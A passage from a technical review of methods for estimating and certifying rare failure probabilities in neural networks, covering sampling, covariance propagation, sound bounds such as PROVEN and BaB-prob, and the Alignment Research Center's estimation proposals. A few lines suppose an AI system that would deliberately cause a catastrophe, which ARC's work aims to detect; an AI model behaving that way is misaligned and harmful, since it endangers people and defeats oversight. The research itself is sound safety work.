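|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition, corrected | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Staged sampling of activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling now ranks last because it often fails to find any input that produces the rarest tokens and then returns zero. How much this hurts its score depends on the penalty for a zero, which Parulekar and Liu had to choose, so the two studies don't show which family is more accurate in general. The uncalibrated comparison is still the relevant one for a certificate, where an estimated failure probability of zero is about the worst output a method can give.

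Quadratic logit decomposition's estimates were mostly too high, and by more for rarer tokens. One plausible reason is that the method pairs halves of activation vectors that no real input would produce together. The figures don't support relying on this tendency for a certificate. Under a version of the loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, the method's average loss for hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model was about 14,600. An estimate 1,000 times too high has a loss of only about 6, so some of the estimates must have been severely low.

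### Heavy tails and outlier dimensions

Parulekar and Liu's staged method needs an explicit distribution for the activations, so it shows what happens when that distribution is Gaussian. They tested this on the two-layer model with 12 tokens from each of three input distributions and counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. These are the results for hexadecimal strings, the hardest case.

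| Distribution fitted to each rescaled coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | about 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

All of these treat the coordinates as independent, and the method always rescales them to variance 1. The choice made little difference for Python code ending in a colon or for English words. So a Gaussian tail can cause serious errors in a trained network but doesn't always, and the mean and covariance don't indicate whether it will.

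With a joint Student-t distribution, in which large values tend to occur in many coordinates at once, the 8% fell to zero. This is only a hint about the effect of dependence in the tail, because the change comes from a single token out of 12. Noise in the reference values is too small to explain the main result. At a probability of one in a billion, the $2^{32}$ samples contain about four hits, so the relative standard error is 48%, far less than a factor of 1,000.

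Parulekar and Liu also confirmed earlier findings that a few coordinates of the activation vector in large language models vary far more than the rest. Covariance propagation can record these unequal variances, but the next weighted sum may not be close to normal. If one of 512 independent coordinates has 100 times the standard deviation of the others and the weights are equal, it supplies 95% of the sum's variance, and the sum's distribution takes on the shape of that coordinate's distribution, whether or not it is normal.

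Sparse features cause a similar problem. Researchers commonly look for interpretable features in language models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active on any input. A feature that is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 0.5 about 4 times in 10 million, while the feature does so 1 time in 100. This error shrinks when a later neuron sums many independent features, but remains when the neuron responds to only one or two.

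All the language-model evidence comes from models with at most four layers, run on inputs made of independent tokens. Nobody has shown whether activations in today's much larger models have tails of the same weight or are closer to normally distributed.

### Pointing out the missing relation

Defenders of the presumption can accept all of these examples, because the presumption is open to revision. In each small network, one piece of information corrects the estimate. Given that a single fact drives the 20 features, the estimator counts that fact once and gives 1 in 100. Given that both layers compute $h(x)$, it models them with a single coin toss and gives 1.

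The Alignment Research Center works through a case of this kind using a logical formula with $C$ clauses. Each clause mentions three variables and holds with probability $7/8$ when they are set at random. If the clauses are independent, the whole formula holds with probability $(7/8)^C$. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses, always in the form that makes the clause true when the variable is true. Setting it to true then satisfies all 20 at once. Accounting for this, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, makes the estimate about seven times as large.

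For a trained network, one hope is to start from an estimate that treats the weights as random and then add the information that training used to select them. The reasoning is that training is an efficient process that had this information, so a parallel process using similar compute should be able to learn it too. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part. They expect this to require access to the training history and leave the details to future work.

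The Alignment Research Center also needs less accurate estimates than it would need to certify that a failure rate is below one in a billion. It wants to distinguish an AI system that would deliberately cause a catastrophe from one that would not. For this, an estimate only has to show that some conditions would trigger the behaviour, so it can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Although training found the relations, we may not be able to read them off, because training produces a set of weights and no list of the dependencies that make them work. Searching for the dependencies directly is infeasible, since a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about $4 \times 10^{61}$ different groups of 20. Pairwise correlations would not narrow the search much for a cause as rare as one in a million. The result also doesn't show whether a relation was missed, because presuming independence gives $10^{-40}$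 for the 20 features whether they are independent or one fact drives them all.

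## Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

When the dependence between neurons is unknown, a verifier can still compute bounds that hold for every possible dependence. These bounds are very weak if they are computed neuron by neuron. Most sound methods avoid the problem by computing probabilities only at the input, where the distribution is specified as part of the claim being verified.

### What it costs to assume nothing

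Suppose each of 100 neurons stays within some range with probability 99%. If the neurons are independent, they all stay in range with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%. If they always leave their ranges together, the probability is 99%. If exactly one neuron, chosen uniformly at random, leaves its range each time, the probability is zero, even though each neuron still stays in range 99% of the time.

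The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the limits for any events with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \le \Pr(\text{all occur}) \le \min_i p_i.$$

The upper limit holds because the probability that all the events occur together cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the failure probabilities, which is zero here because they add up to 100%. Each limit is attained under some dependence, so the 100 individual probabilities alone cannot give tighter limits. To guarantee that all 100 neurons stay in range with probability 99%, each neuron would need to stay in range with probability 99.99%.

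The same reasoning bounds a sum. In the two-neuron example, $s = a_1 + a_2$ can exceed 3 only if at least one activation exceeds 1.5. Each does so with probability 6.7%, so $s$ exceeds 3 with probability at most 13.4%. Since $s$ also exceeds 3 whenever $a_1$ does, the probability is at least 0.13%. The true probability is 4.2%. Repeating the argument for every limit $t$ gives a guaranteed band around the distribution function of $s$, the probability that $s$ is at most $t$.

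The band becomes too wide to be useful as the number of neurons grows. The probability that the sum of 100 such activations exceeds 60 is below 0.1% if they are independent and 27% if they are identical. An upper bound that holds for every dependence must therefore be at least 27%.

### Computing probabilities only at the input

Hidden neurons are not free to depend on one another in any way at all, because every one of them is a function of the same input. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, use this to avoid modelling their dependence. They enclose the margin $g(x)$ between the correct class and another class between two linear functions of the input:

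$$A^L x + d^L \le g(x) \le A^U x + d^U.$$

Worst-case provers such as CROWN already compute these functions. If a pre-activation $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its ReLU is at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ and at least $z$, both of which are linear in $z$. The provers replace the ReLUs with such linear bounds, from the last layer back to the first, to get a bound on the output that is a linear function of the input.

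Whenever the lower function is positive, so is the margin. For Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ around the image $x_0$, this gives

$$\Pr(g(X) > 0) \ \ge\ \Pr(A^L X + d^L > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{A^L x_0 + d^L}{\sqrt{A^L \Sigma (A^L)^\top}}\right).$$

This resembles the class-margin formula of covariance propagation, but the Gaussian variable here is exactly Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of inputs. Any other threshold can replace the zero, and varying the threshold gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the margin's whole distribution function.

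The linear functions are valid only inside a chosen ball around $x_0$, and Gaussian noise can push the input outside any such ball. A verifier has to subtract the probability of this from the guaranteed probability, or else restrict the guarantee to truncated noise. Wang and Tsiotras truncate the noise to a ball that holds 99.7% of the probability, so a 95% certificate in their experiments guarantees 94.7% for the original noise.

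The method's bounds are loose. In the two-neuron example, if the inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each restricted to between −3 and 3, each ReLU is at most $(z+3)/2$, so $s$ is at most $(z_1+z_2)/2 + 3$. The probability that this expression is at most 3 is exactly 50%. After subtracting 0.5% for the chance that an input falls outside the range, the method guarantees only that $s$ is at most 3 with probability at least 49%, while the true probability is 95.8%.

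Weng and colleagues assume that the noise is either Gaussian, or bounded and independent from pixel to pixel. Independence here is an assumption about the input. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, accepting one failure in 10,000 raised the largest noise they could certify by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones, compared with a worst-case proof, with almost no extra computation.

The actual gain is much smaller than the factor of 6.5 that Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for sums of independent bounded terms, gives for a linear function with the same weight $w$ on all 784 pixels. If the noise on each pixel is at most $\varepsilon$, the worst case shifts the function by $784w\varepsilon$. If the noise is also independent with mean zero, the inequality limits the shift to $120w\varepsilon$ in all but one case in 10,000. The actual gain is smaller probably because the linear functions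 still have to hold for every input in the ball, and they get looser as the ball grows.

Fazlyab and colleagues need to know less about the input. Their worst-case proof covers an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability $p$. The ellipsoid's size comes from the chi-squared distribution for a Gaussian input, and from Chebyshev's bound for any other input with a known mean and covariance. With 784 pixels and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 30 standard deviations in the Gaussian case and 280 with Chebyshev's bound.

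The proof replaces each ReLU by conditions on its input $z$ and output $y$. The conditions $y \ge z$, $y \ge 0$ and $y^2 = zy$ hold for a ReLU and for no other function. Two neurons in the same layer also satisfy

$$(y_j - y_i)^2 \le (y_j - y_i)(z_j - z_i),$$

because a ReLU never widens or reverses the difference between two numbers. A solver then looks for multipliers with which these conditions together imply that the output lies in some ellipsoid, and chooses the smallest ellipsoid it can prove. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices whose quadratic forms must not be negative.

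Even a perfect proof of this kind can give a weak bound, because every input outside the ellipsoid counts as a failure. In the two-neuron example, the largest ellipsoid on which $s$ never exceeds 3 contains 77.6% of the Gaussian probability. If only the mean and covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ were known, the ellipsoid would be guaranteed to contain at least 33% of the probability.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. When each layer is wider than the last, the method has to handle all the layers in one larger problem, so the matrices grow quickly.

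### Splitting the problem into cases

If a single bound is too loose, it leaves the claim undecided. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases, bounds each one, and keeps dividing those that are still undecided.

Like Li and colleagues, Boetius and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and add up the probabilities of those proved safe or unsafe. At each step, their algorithm uses CROWN to bound the output on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, then splits any that remain undecided in two. The resulting bounds on the probability are valid at every step, provided CROWN's bounds are. They converge to the true value unless the output has a positive probability of landing exactly on the boundary of the output region. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

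The method works with any input distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box. This includes discrete variables, mixtures, and Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables through conditional probabilities. It also handles correlated Gaussian inputs if the user adds a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones. The method can also check conditions on several probabilities at once, such as the fairness rule that a hiring network must accept disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones.

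Boetius and colleagues computed bounds that tighten with running time for ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For one of them, they bounded the share of inputs that violate a safety property between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An older method took almost nine hours to compute the exact value, 1.43%.

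The difficulty depends mainly on the number of inputs. On networks that predict income from census data, the algorithm handled seven variables in under 30 minutes but did not finish with eight within an hour. With four variables, widening the hidden layer to 10,000 neurons made little difference, although Boetius and colleagues caution that the wider networks may not have learned anything more complicated. Exhaustive splitting is infeasible for images, since splitting the range of each of 784 pixels once produces about $10^{236}$ boxes.

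Wang and Tsiotras therefore split on pre-activations in BaB-prob. Each split creates one case where a chosen pre-activation is negative and one where it isn't. That neuron's ReLU is linear in both cases, so the linear bounds on it are exact. The probability of a case is the probability that the input satisfies a list of linear inequalities, and summing over the cases bounds the probability for the whole network.

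In the two-neuron example, splitting on the sign of $z_1$ raises the guarantee from 49% to 86.8%. Splitting on $z_2$ as well makes every case linear and gives the exact 95.8%. The same happens in any ReLU network once every neuron is settled, so the algorithm always finishes in principle. But $m$ unsettled neurons can produce up to $2^m$ cases, so the order of splitting matters. One version of BaB-prob always splits a neuron in the earliest unsettled layer, where the splitting condition needs no approximation. Another estimates how much each split would improve the bound.

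### Success rates and times

Wang and Tsiotras compared these methods directly, with a required probability of 95%, a limit of 120 seconds per problem and one high-end graphics card. They wrote their own version of PROVEN because its code is not public. The table shows the share of problems each method decided and its average time, for a selection of trained networks. Each image problem is to decide whether noise makes one particular wrong class outscore the right one.

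| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob, earliest layer first | BaB-prob, estimated improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70%, 0.02 s | 33%, 80 s | 100%, 0.25 s | 100%, 0.25 s |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7%, 0.05 s | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 65 s | 20%, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50%, 0.05 s | 43%, 68 s | 100%, 7 s | 83%, 23 s |
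| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3%, 0.05 s | 0%, 120 s | 13%, 108 s | 33%, 85 s |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 3,072 | 49%, 0.17 s | 7%, 112 s | 52%, 60 s | 57%, 57 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10%, 0.03 s | 92%, 15 s | 48%, 64 s | 48%, 66 s |

Splitting the input is clearly better with five inputs, and splitting pre-activations is better with hundreds or thousands. PROVEN takes a fraction of a second, and if it doesn't succeed in that time, running it longer doesn't help.

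The semidefinite method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem, using a machine with 64 gigabytes, and ran out of time on ACAS Xu. Wang and Tsiotras also ran all the methods without a time limit on toy networks with up to 16 inputs, where 49 of the claims were true. Both splitting approaches confirmed all 49, PROVEN confirmed 9, and the semidefinite method confirmed none.

These comparisons are the largest in scale for this group of methods as of 2026. Their biggest fully connected network has 10,240 hidden neurons and about 12.6 million weights. Memory limited the CIFAR-100 tests to medium-sized models.

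These results depend on the noise being very weak. For MNIST, the ball holding 99.7% of the noise has a radius of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of one grey level in an 8-bit image, and 150 times weaker than the noise on the noisy 3. For CIFAR-10 the radius is half as large, which may explain why the ten-layer network was easier to verify there.

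The BaB-prob certificates are also not strictly sound. The algorithm is sound in theory, but computing the probability that many linear inequalities hold together under high-dimensional Gaussian noise is slow, so the implementation estimates it from 100,000 random inputs for each case. In the terms of Boetius and colleagues, the verifier is "probably sound". Wang and Tsiotras calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they decided. The true confidence may be somewhat lower, because their formula treats the set of cases as fixed, but the program keeps splitting cases until the estimates pass the threshold.

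A verifier that relies on random draws has to compete with plain sampling. About 180 random inputs without a failure would support the same 95% claim with 99.99% confidence, and the network can process them in a fraction of a second. Wang and Tsiotras took their reference answers for the toy networks from a sampling tool. BaB-prob would have an advantage over sampling if it computed the probability of each case exactly.

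### Bounding the dependence itself

All these methods except the semidefinite one require a fully specified input distribution. That distribution is often unknown, as with the camera whose pixel noise may or may not be correlated. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, propagate this uncertainty through the network.

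A probability box describes one uncertain variable by a lower and an upper distribution function, with the true one somewhere between them. A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from their individual distributions. For two variables with distribution functions $F$ and $G$, it is the function $C$ in

$$\Pr(X \le x,\ Y \le y) = C\big(F(x), G(y)\big).$$

Under independence, $C(u,v) = uv$. Every copula lies between the Fréchet bounds, $\max(0, u+v-1)$ and $\min(u,v)$. An imprecise copula is a narrower pair of limits that reflects what is known about the dependence. If nothing is known about it, two neurons are both above their medians between 0% and 50% of the time. If their copula is at least $uv$ everywhere, as it is for positively correlated Gaussian variables, the range is 25% to 50%. In the two-neuron example, where the correlation is 0.5, the figure is 33%.

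To make this computable, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues divide each variable's range into intervals and give each interval a minimum and a maximum probability. At an affine step, they take every combination of one interval per input, compute the output interval by interval arithmetic, and bound the combination's probability using the imprecise copula. They also record which combinations led to which output intervals, so the output copula can include the dependence that the network creates when several neurons use the same input. At a ReLU, they merge all the intervals that reach zero or below, since the ReLU may send any part of them to exactly zero.

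The method gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each output's distribution function, and limits on how the outputs can depend on one another. These guarantees hold for every input distribution that fits the stated limits, and none of the other methods offers guarantees this general.

But the computation grows exponentially with both the number of neurons per layer and the number of intervals. Ten inputs with ten intervals each give ten billion combinations after one affine step, and the next layer has to combine the results again. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, so there are no verified networks, success rates or running times to report. They expect to have to merge intervals further to keep it practical, and each merger would loosen the bounds.

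### Compared with covariance propagation

The table compares the approaches' results for the probability that $s$ is at most 3 in the two-neuron example. The true probability is 95.8%.

| Approach | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Gaussian formula with exact mean and variance | 98.7% |
| Separate distributions of $a_1$ and $a_2$, any dependence | at least 86.6% |
| Cantelli's inequality with exact mean and variance | at least 83.3% |
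| Best possible input ellipsoid | at least 77.6% |
| Linear bounds, no splits | at least 49% |
| Linear bounds, one split | at least 86.8% |
| Linear bounds, two splits | 95.8% |

The Gaussian formula is closer to the true value than most of the other methods, but it is the only one that would give a false certificate. The bounds are conservative, and splitting can tighten them as far as time allows. Attempts to make covariance propagation conservative too, such as the inflated covariances of Zhen and colleagues, have not produced a guarantee.

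The two approaches also reach their limits for different reasons. In a network with ten layers of 1,024 neurons, covariance propagation takes about as much computation as 2,000 samples, regardless of the image or noise level. Sound verification becomes harder as the noise grows, because more neurons can switch between active and inactive. With the much stronger noise on the noisy 3, covariance propagation would still give an estimate at once, while a sound method might return nothing useful.

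Sound methods have an advantage when the failure rate to be certified is very low. For 784 pixels, a ball that contains Gaussian noise with probability 99.7% has a radius of 29.9 standard deviations, and one that misses it once in a billion times has a radius of 32.3. PROVEN's linear bounds therefore have to hold over a ball whose radius is only 8% larger, and a formula still gives the probability. A sampling test of the same claim needs three billion runs without a failure, so BaB-prob's 100,000 draws per case would give practically no confidence in it. If the noise is weak enough for the linear bounds to stay tight, PROVEN can certify very low failure rates, where the Gaussian approximation is least reliable.

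## Modelling the activations jointly

When sound methods leave a claim about a trained network undecided, a useful estimate needs a better model of the activations than one Gaussian per layer. The model has to represent common causes and heavy tails within a layer, as well as values that several layers compute separately. The Alignment Research Center has proposed several replacements, but none is yet a working estimator for deep trained networks.

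### Independent linear features

One proposal still works layer by layer but replaces the Gaussian with a sum of independently weighted directions:

$$x = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j + \text{noise}.$$

The directions $v_j$ are fixed vectors of activations. The weights $\alpha_j$ are random and independent of one another, and each can have a distribution of any shape.

This presumes that directions are independent, rather than neurons, which can help a great deal. Suppose one fact drives 20 features, so that they all fire together on 1% of inputs. A single direction that includes all 20 describes them exactly if its weight is 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest. The probability that all 20 fire is then 1 in 100, whereas the Gaussian formula gave about $10^{-22}$.

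Other kinds of dependence don't fit this form. For example, two features that each fire sometimes but never together produce three possible points, because either neither fires, only the first does, or only the second does. Two directions with independent weights produce at least four, because each value of one weight can occur with each value of the other.

Sparse autoencoders already find such directions, but they learn them from sampled activations, which are unlikely to include a rare failure. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, show how to fit the directions without samples. A variational autoencoder has a decoder, which generates activations from the weights, and an encoder, which guesses the weights from the activations. Its loss for one layer is

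$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\alpha \mid x)\,\|\,P(\alpha)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(x \mid \alpha)\big].$$

Here $P(\alpha)$ is the fitted distribution of the weights, $Q(\alpha \mid x)$ is the encoder's estimate of their distribution given $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is large when $Q(\alpha \mid x)$ is far from $P(\alpha)$, and the second when the weights reconstruct the activations poorly. Up to a constant, the loss is an upper bound on the divergence between the layer's distribution, as computed from the previous layer's model, and the distribution fitted to it. The loss becomes the usual sparse autoencoder loss, up to a scale factor and a constant, when the weights are exponentially distributed, the noise is Gaussian and the encoder returns a single value of $\alpha$ for each $x$.

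The calculation avoids sampling because the encoder's guess for each weight depends on the activations only through $t$ weighted sums. In the model, the terms of each sum are independent, so repeated convolution gives its distribution. The amount of arithmetic grows exponentially with $t$. With 100 grid points per quantity, the joint distribution has 10,000 entries for $t = 1$ and 100 million for $t = 3$.

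The method also lets each step of the network apply a nonlinear function in only one direction, so an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons becomes about 1,024 steps, each with its own approximate fit. Christiano and colleagues themselves call the method's applicability "fairly narrow".

### A loss that overlooks the tail

Even a perfectly computed loss can give little reason to represent a rare event. Take the earlier case where a fact true of one input in a million makes all 20 features fire, while otherwise they fire independently on 1% of inputs. Adding one shared direction to the 20 separate ones represents this almost exactly. Leaving it out lowers the estimated probability that all 20 fire from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-40}$, but it raises the Kullback–Leibler divergence by only

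$$10^{-6} \times \ln\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-40}} \approx 0.00008.$$

Estimating that a single feature fires 1.13% of the time, when the true rate is 1%, has about the same effect on the divergence. A model that can represent only a limited number of directions will therefore use them for common variation first.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be almost useless for describing typical inputs but decisive for estimating the risk of catastrophe. It wants a loss that is more sensitive to such features and lists how to define one as a major open question. The loss could give more weight to activations close to failure, though in an early layer it may be unclear which activations those are.

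### One model for all layers

Only a description that covers both layers can record that the two computed values are the same, so better features within one layer don't solve the repeated-computation problem.

In the earlier version with two input bits, the first layer computes the product of the bits, $y$, and the second layer computes the same product again, $y'$. A covariance matrix for both layers together includes the covariance of $y$ and $y'$, whose true value is 1. The difference $y - y'$ then has variance zero, so the matrix correctly implies that $y$ and $y'$ are always equal.

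Storing such a matrix is feasible for medium-sized networks. Ten layers of 1,024 neurons need about 105 million entries, or 420 megabytes. Finding the right entries is difficult because the Gaussian formulas would give $y$ and $y'$ a covariance of zero.

The Alignment Research Center hopes for a method that detects when two layers perform similar computations. This is easy if the layers use identical weights, but much harder if they compute the same function in different ways. A general test for equal functions would also solve the famously hard problem of checking whether a logical formula can ever be true, because a formula that can never be true computes the same function as the constant "false".

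### The consistency dilemma

The Alignment Research Center also doubts that any probability distribution over the whole network's activations can be good enough. Its argument uses an example by Eric Neyman and has the following steps.

1. A model assigns probabilities to complete sets of activations, from the input to the output. Its estimate of the failure probability is the total probability of the sets that end in failure.
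2. Some input produces each set that can really occur. Call these sets consistent.
3. If the model allows only consistent sets, it amounts to a distribution over inputs. Its estimate is the exact failure probability for that distribution, which may differ from the one in the claim.
4. A positive estimate therefore proves that some input causes a failure.
5. Some functions make this hard to prove. Suppose a function of $N$ possible inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one input, and no feasible calculation can tell which. The model must then generally answer 0, although $1/(2N)$ is a reasonable guess.
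6. If the model also allows inconsistent sets, a network can expose the error by checking its own calculations. Real activations always pass such checks, but the model gives them some chance of failing.

Plain sampling illustrates the third step. A list of sampled inputs, each with its activations, is a consistent model. If none of the samples fails, its estimate is zero. For the functions in the fifth step, always answering zero has twice the mean squared error of answering $1/(2N)$. For verification, the larger problem is that always answering zero gives no warning in the half of cases where a failure exists.

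Covariance propagation has the problem in the sixth step. In the two-neuron example, it gives $s$ a 21% chance of being negative, which no input can produce. Small inconsistencies can also add up. If a model gives each of 1,000 checks an independent 0.1% chance of failing, it predicts a 63% chance that at least one fails, even though none ever does.

The argument is strongest against a method meant to work for every network. It relies on functions that are hard to analyse (the Alignment Research Center thinks suitable logical formulas probably exist) and on networks that check for exactly what the modelled distribution gets wrong. A distribution could still be accurate on trained networks that contain no such functions or checks.

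### Moments without a distribution

The proposed solution is to keep a list of moments, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any single distribution has them all. The list can then include a mean of $1/(2N)$ even if no input causes the failure. The list may contain contradictions, but only ones that no one has identified.

Cumulant propagation already works this way, so it can give a square a negative average. The Alignment Research Center mentions the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example of what a better procedure might look like. This algorithm assigns an average to every product of up to $d$ variables and requires the square of every polynomial of degree up to $d/2$ to have an average of at least zero.

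Such a check can accept moments that no distribution has. Suppose three variables each take the value +1 or −1 with mean zero, and every pair has correlation −1/2. No weighted sum of them has negative variance, so the list passes the check for $d = 2$. But the correlations imply that each pair disagrees 75% of the time, or 2.25 disagreements on average, and at most two of the three pairs can disagree at once. A network that fails only when all three pairs disagree would never fail, but these moments imply that it fails at least 25% of the time.

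The check for $d = 4$ finds the contradiction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)^2\big] = 4 + 4 \times (-1.5) = -2.$$

For 1,000 variables, this check needs a matrix with about 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. Some relations, like the product of 20 bits in the earlier example, appear only at a much higher order.

The algorithm also normally gives a range of failure probabilities. The true moments satisfy all its requirements, so the ends of that range are valid bounds, but choosing a best guess between them takes a further rule. Keeping moments therefore avoids the argument against consistent models, but does not settle which contradictions an estimator has to rule out.

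### Adding dependence to a logical formula

Logical formulas are small enough to test how much each added dependence improves an estimate. The Alignment Research Center uses

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5),$$

where $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". Each of the five variables is true or false with equal probability, and the task is to estimate how often the whole formula is true.

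The probability we want is also the average output of a small neural network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute each clause as $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - k)$, where $k$ is the number of its three terms that are true. Another ReLU subtracts 2 from the sum of the three clauses, so it outputs 1 when all of them hold and 0 otherwise.

Each clause is false for one of the eight settings of its variables. No two clauses can be false together, because each pair has a variable that appears plain in one and negated in the other. The formula is therefore false with probability $3/8$ and true with probability $5/8 = 0.625$ (20 of the 32 assignments). Assuming the clauses are independent would give $(7/8)^3 = 0.670$ for the probability that the formula is true.

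One refinement is to treat the clauses as independent only after fixing how many variables are true. If $m$ of the five are true, the first clause is false with probability $\binom{2}{m-1}/\binom{5}{m}$. (The formula in the Alignment Research Center's post gives the probability that all three terms are true, but a clause needs only one.) For each $m$, we multiply the probabilities that each of the three clauses is true, then average over $m$. This helps when most variables appear with the same sign, because clauses then tend to be true together. Here five terms are plain and four are negated, and the estimate hardly changes.

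Regression treats each variable separately. If $x_3$ is true, the second clause holds and the first has a 3/4 chance of holding. If $x_3$ is false, the first clause holds and the second has a 3/4 chance. Both clauses therefore hold with probability 3/4 instead of 49/64, which lowers the estimate for the whole formula by 0.0137. $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ each lower it by the same amount, while $x_1$ appears only once and changes nothing. Regression weights these revisions to minimise the squared error over all formulas with the same variables but random signs. In this example every revision gets full weight, so the estimate falls to 0.615.

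The table also includes the same formula with every "not" removed, and a method that adds the covariances between pairs of clauses.

| Method | Original formula | Without negations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent clauses | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Independent for a fixed number of true variables | 0.670 | 0.762 |
| Regression on single variables | 0.615 | 0.725 |
| Covariances between clauses | 0.629 | 0.738 |
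| True value | 0.625 | 0.719 |

Regression and covariances both improve the estimate considerably, but neither is always better. The fixed-number method overshoots on the second formula and is only slightly better there than assuming independence. The Alignment Research Center reports that regression has a lower mean squared error than the fixed-number method over random formulas, though regression can produce estimates below 0 or above 1.

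### Why exact answers are out of reach

For three clauses, adding the third cumulant would give the exact answer. With $C$ clauses there are $2^C$ groups to consider, and no shortcut is likely to work for every formula. Deciding whether a formula of this kind can be true is NP-hard, and *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate* (2026) notes that even approximately counting its solutions is NP-hard. This is because an approximation accurate to within some factor would be zero exactly when no solution exists, so it would also show whether the formula can be true.

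Sampling doesn't contradict this, because it bounds only the absolute error. A small ReLU network can compute any such formula, so the same hardness applies to networks.

These are worst-case results. Galanis, Goldberg and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for approximately counting the solutions to random formulas with $k$ terms per clause, even when the number of clauses per variable grows exponentially with $k$ (*Counting Solutions to Random CNF Formulas*). So worst-case hardness alone doesn't rule out good estimates for the networks people train.

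Random signs also make the independence estimate correct on average. Any fixed assignment satisfies a clause with random signs with probability 7/8, so the average fraction of assignments that satisfy a formula with $C$ clauses is exactly $(7/8)^C$. Selecting formulas for how often they are true makes the estimate systematically wrong, and training selects weights in a similar way.

### Separating structure from randomness

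If we knew what training had selected, we could treat only the rest of the weights as random. Suppose each neuron's weight vector in a layer is a multiple of one shared vector plus independent random weights. An estimator could then track the shared signal exactly and use cumulant propagation for the remainder.

Wu and colleagues suggested this kind of split, following Terence Tao's "structure versus randomness" dichotomy. The Alignment Research Center imagines giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order deviations from a Gaussian to track, and updating this advice after every training step. Nobody has found the update rule, which the center compares to the inductive step of a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case.

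The advice could be a distribution of weights from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This distribution would also be a compressed description of the trained weights. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this works as stated, because a network might first apply a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to invert) to its weights and then use the result as new weights. The new weights could have a simple pattern that no compression of the original weights reveals.

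Finding the structure also requires a way to compare candidate explanations. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores each one in bits, adding the information in the explanation to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once the explanation is known. The post's example is an eight-input logical circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

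With no explanation, each output is a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an "or" takes 1 bit and makes "true" 75% likely, which reduces the total to 107.25 bits. Including a pattern in the "not" gates reduces it to 107.17. A further pattern in the "and" and "or" gates implies that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so their "or" must be true and the total falls to 23 bits.

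The Alignment Research Center hopes to minimise this total by gradient descent alongside training. The example suggests this may be difficult. The pattern in the "not" gates lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, so a search that keeps only clear improvements could drop it before reaching the full explanation.

### The matching sampling principle

Since exact answers are infeasible, the Alignment Research Center uses sampling as the standard to match. *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, for every type of network, some estimator that uses the network's structure does at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the weights.

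Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be a network with weights $\theta$, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The explanation $\pi$ may be at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator $G$ must run in about the time of $1/\varepsilon^2$ passes through the network and satisfy

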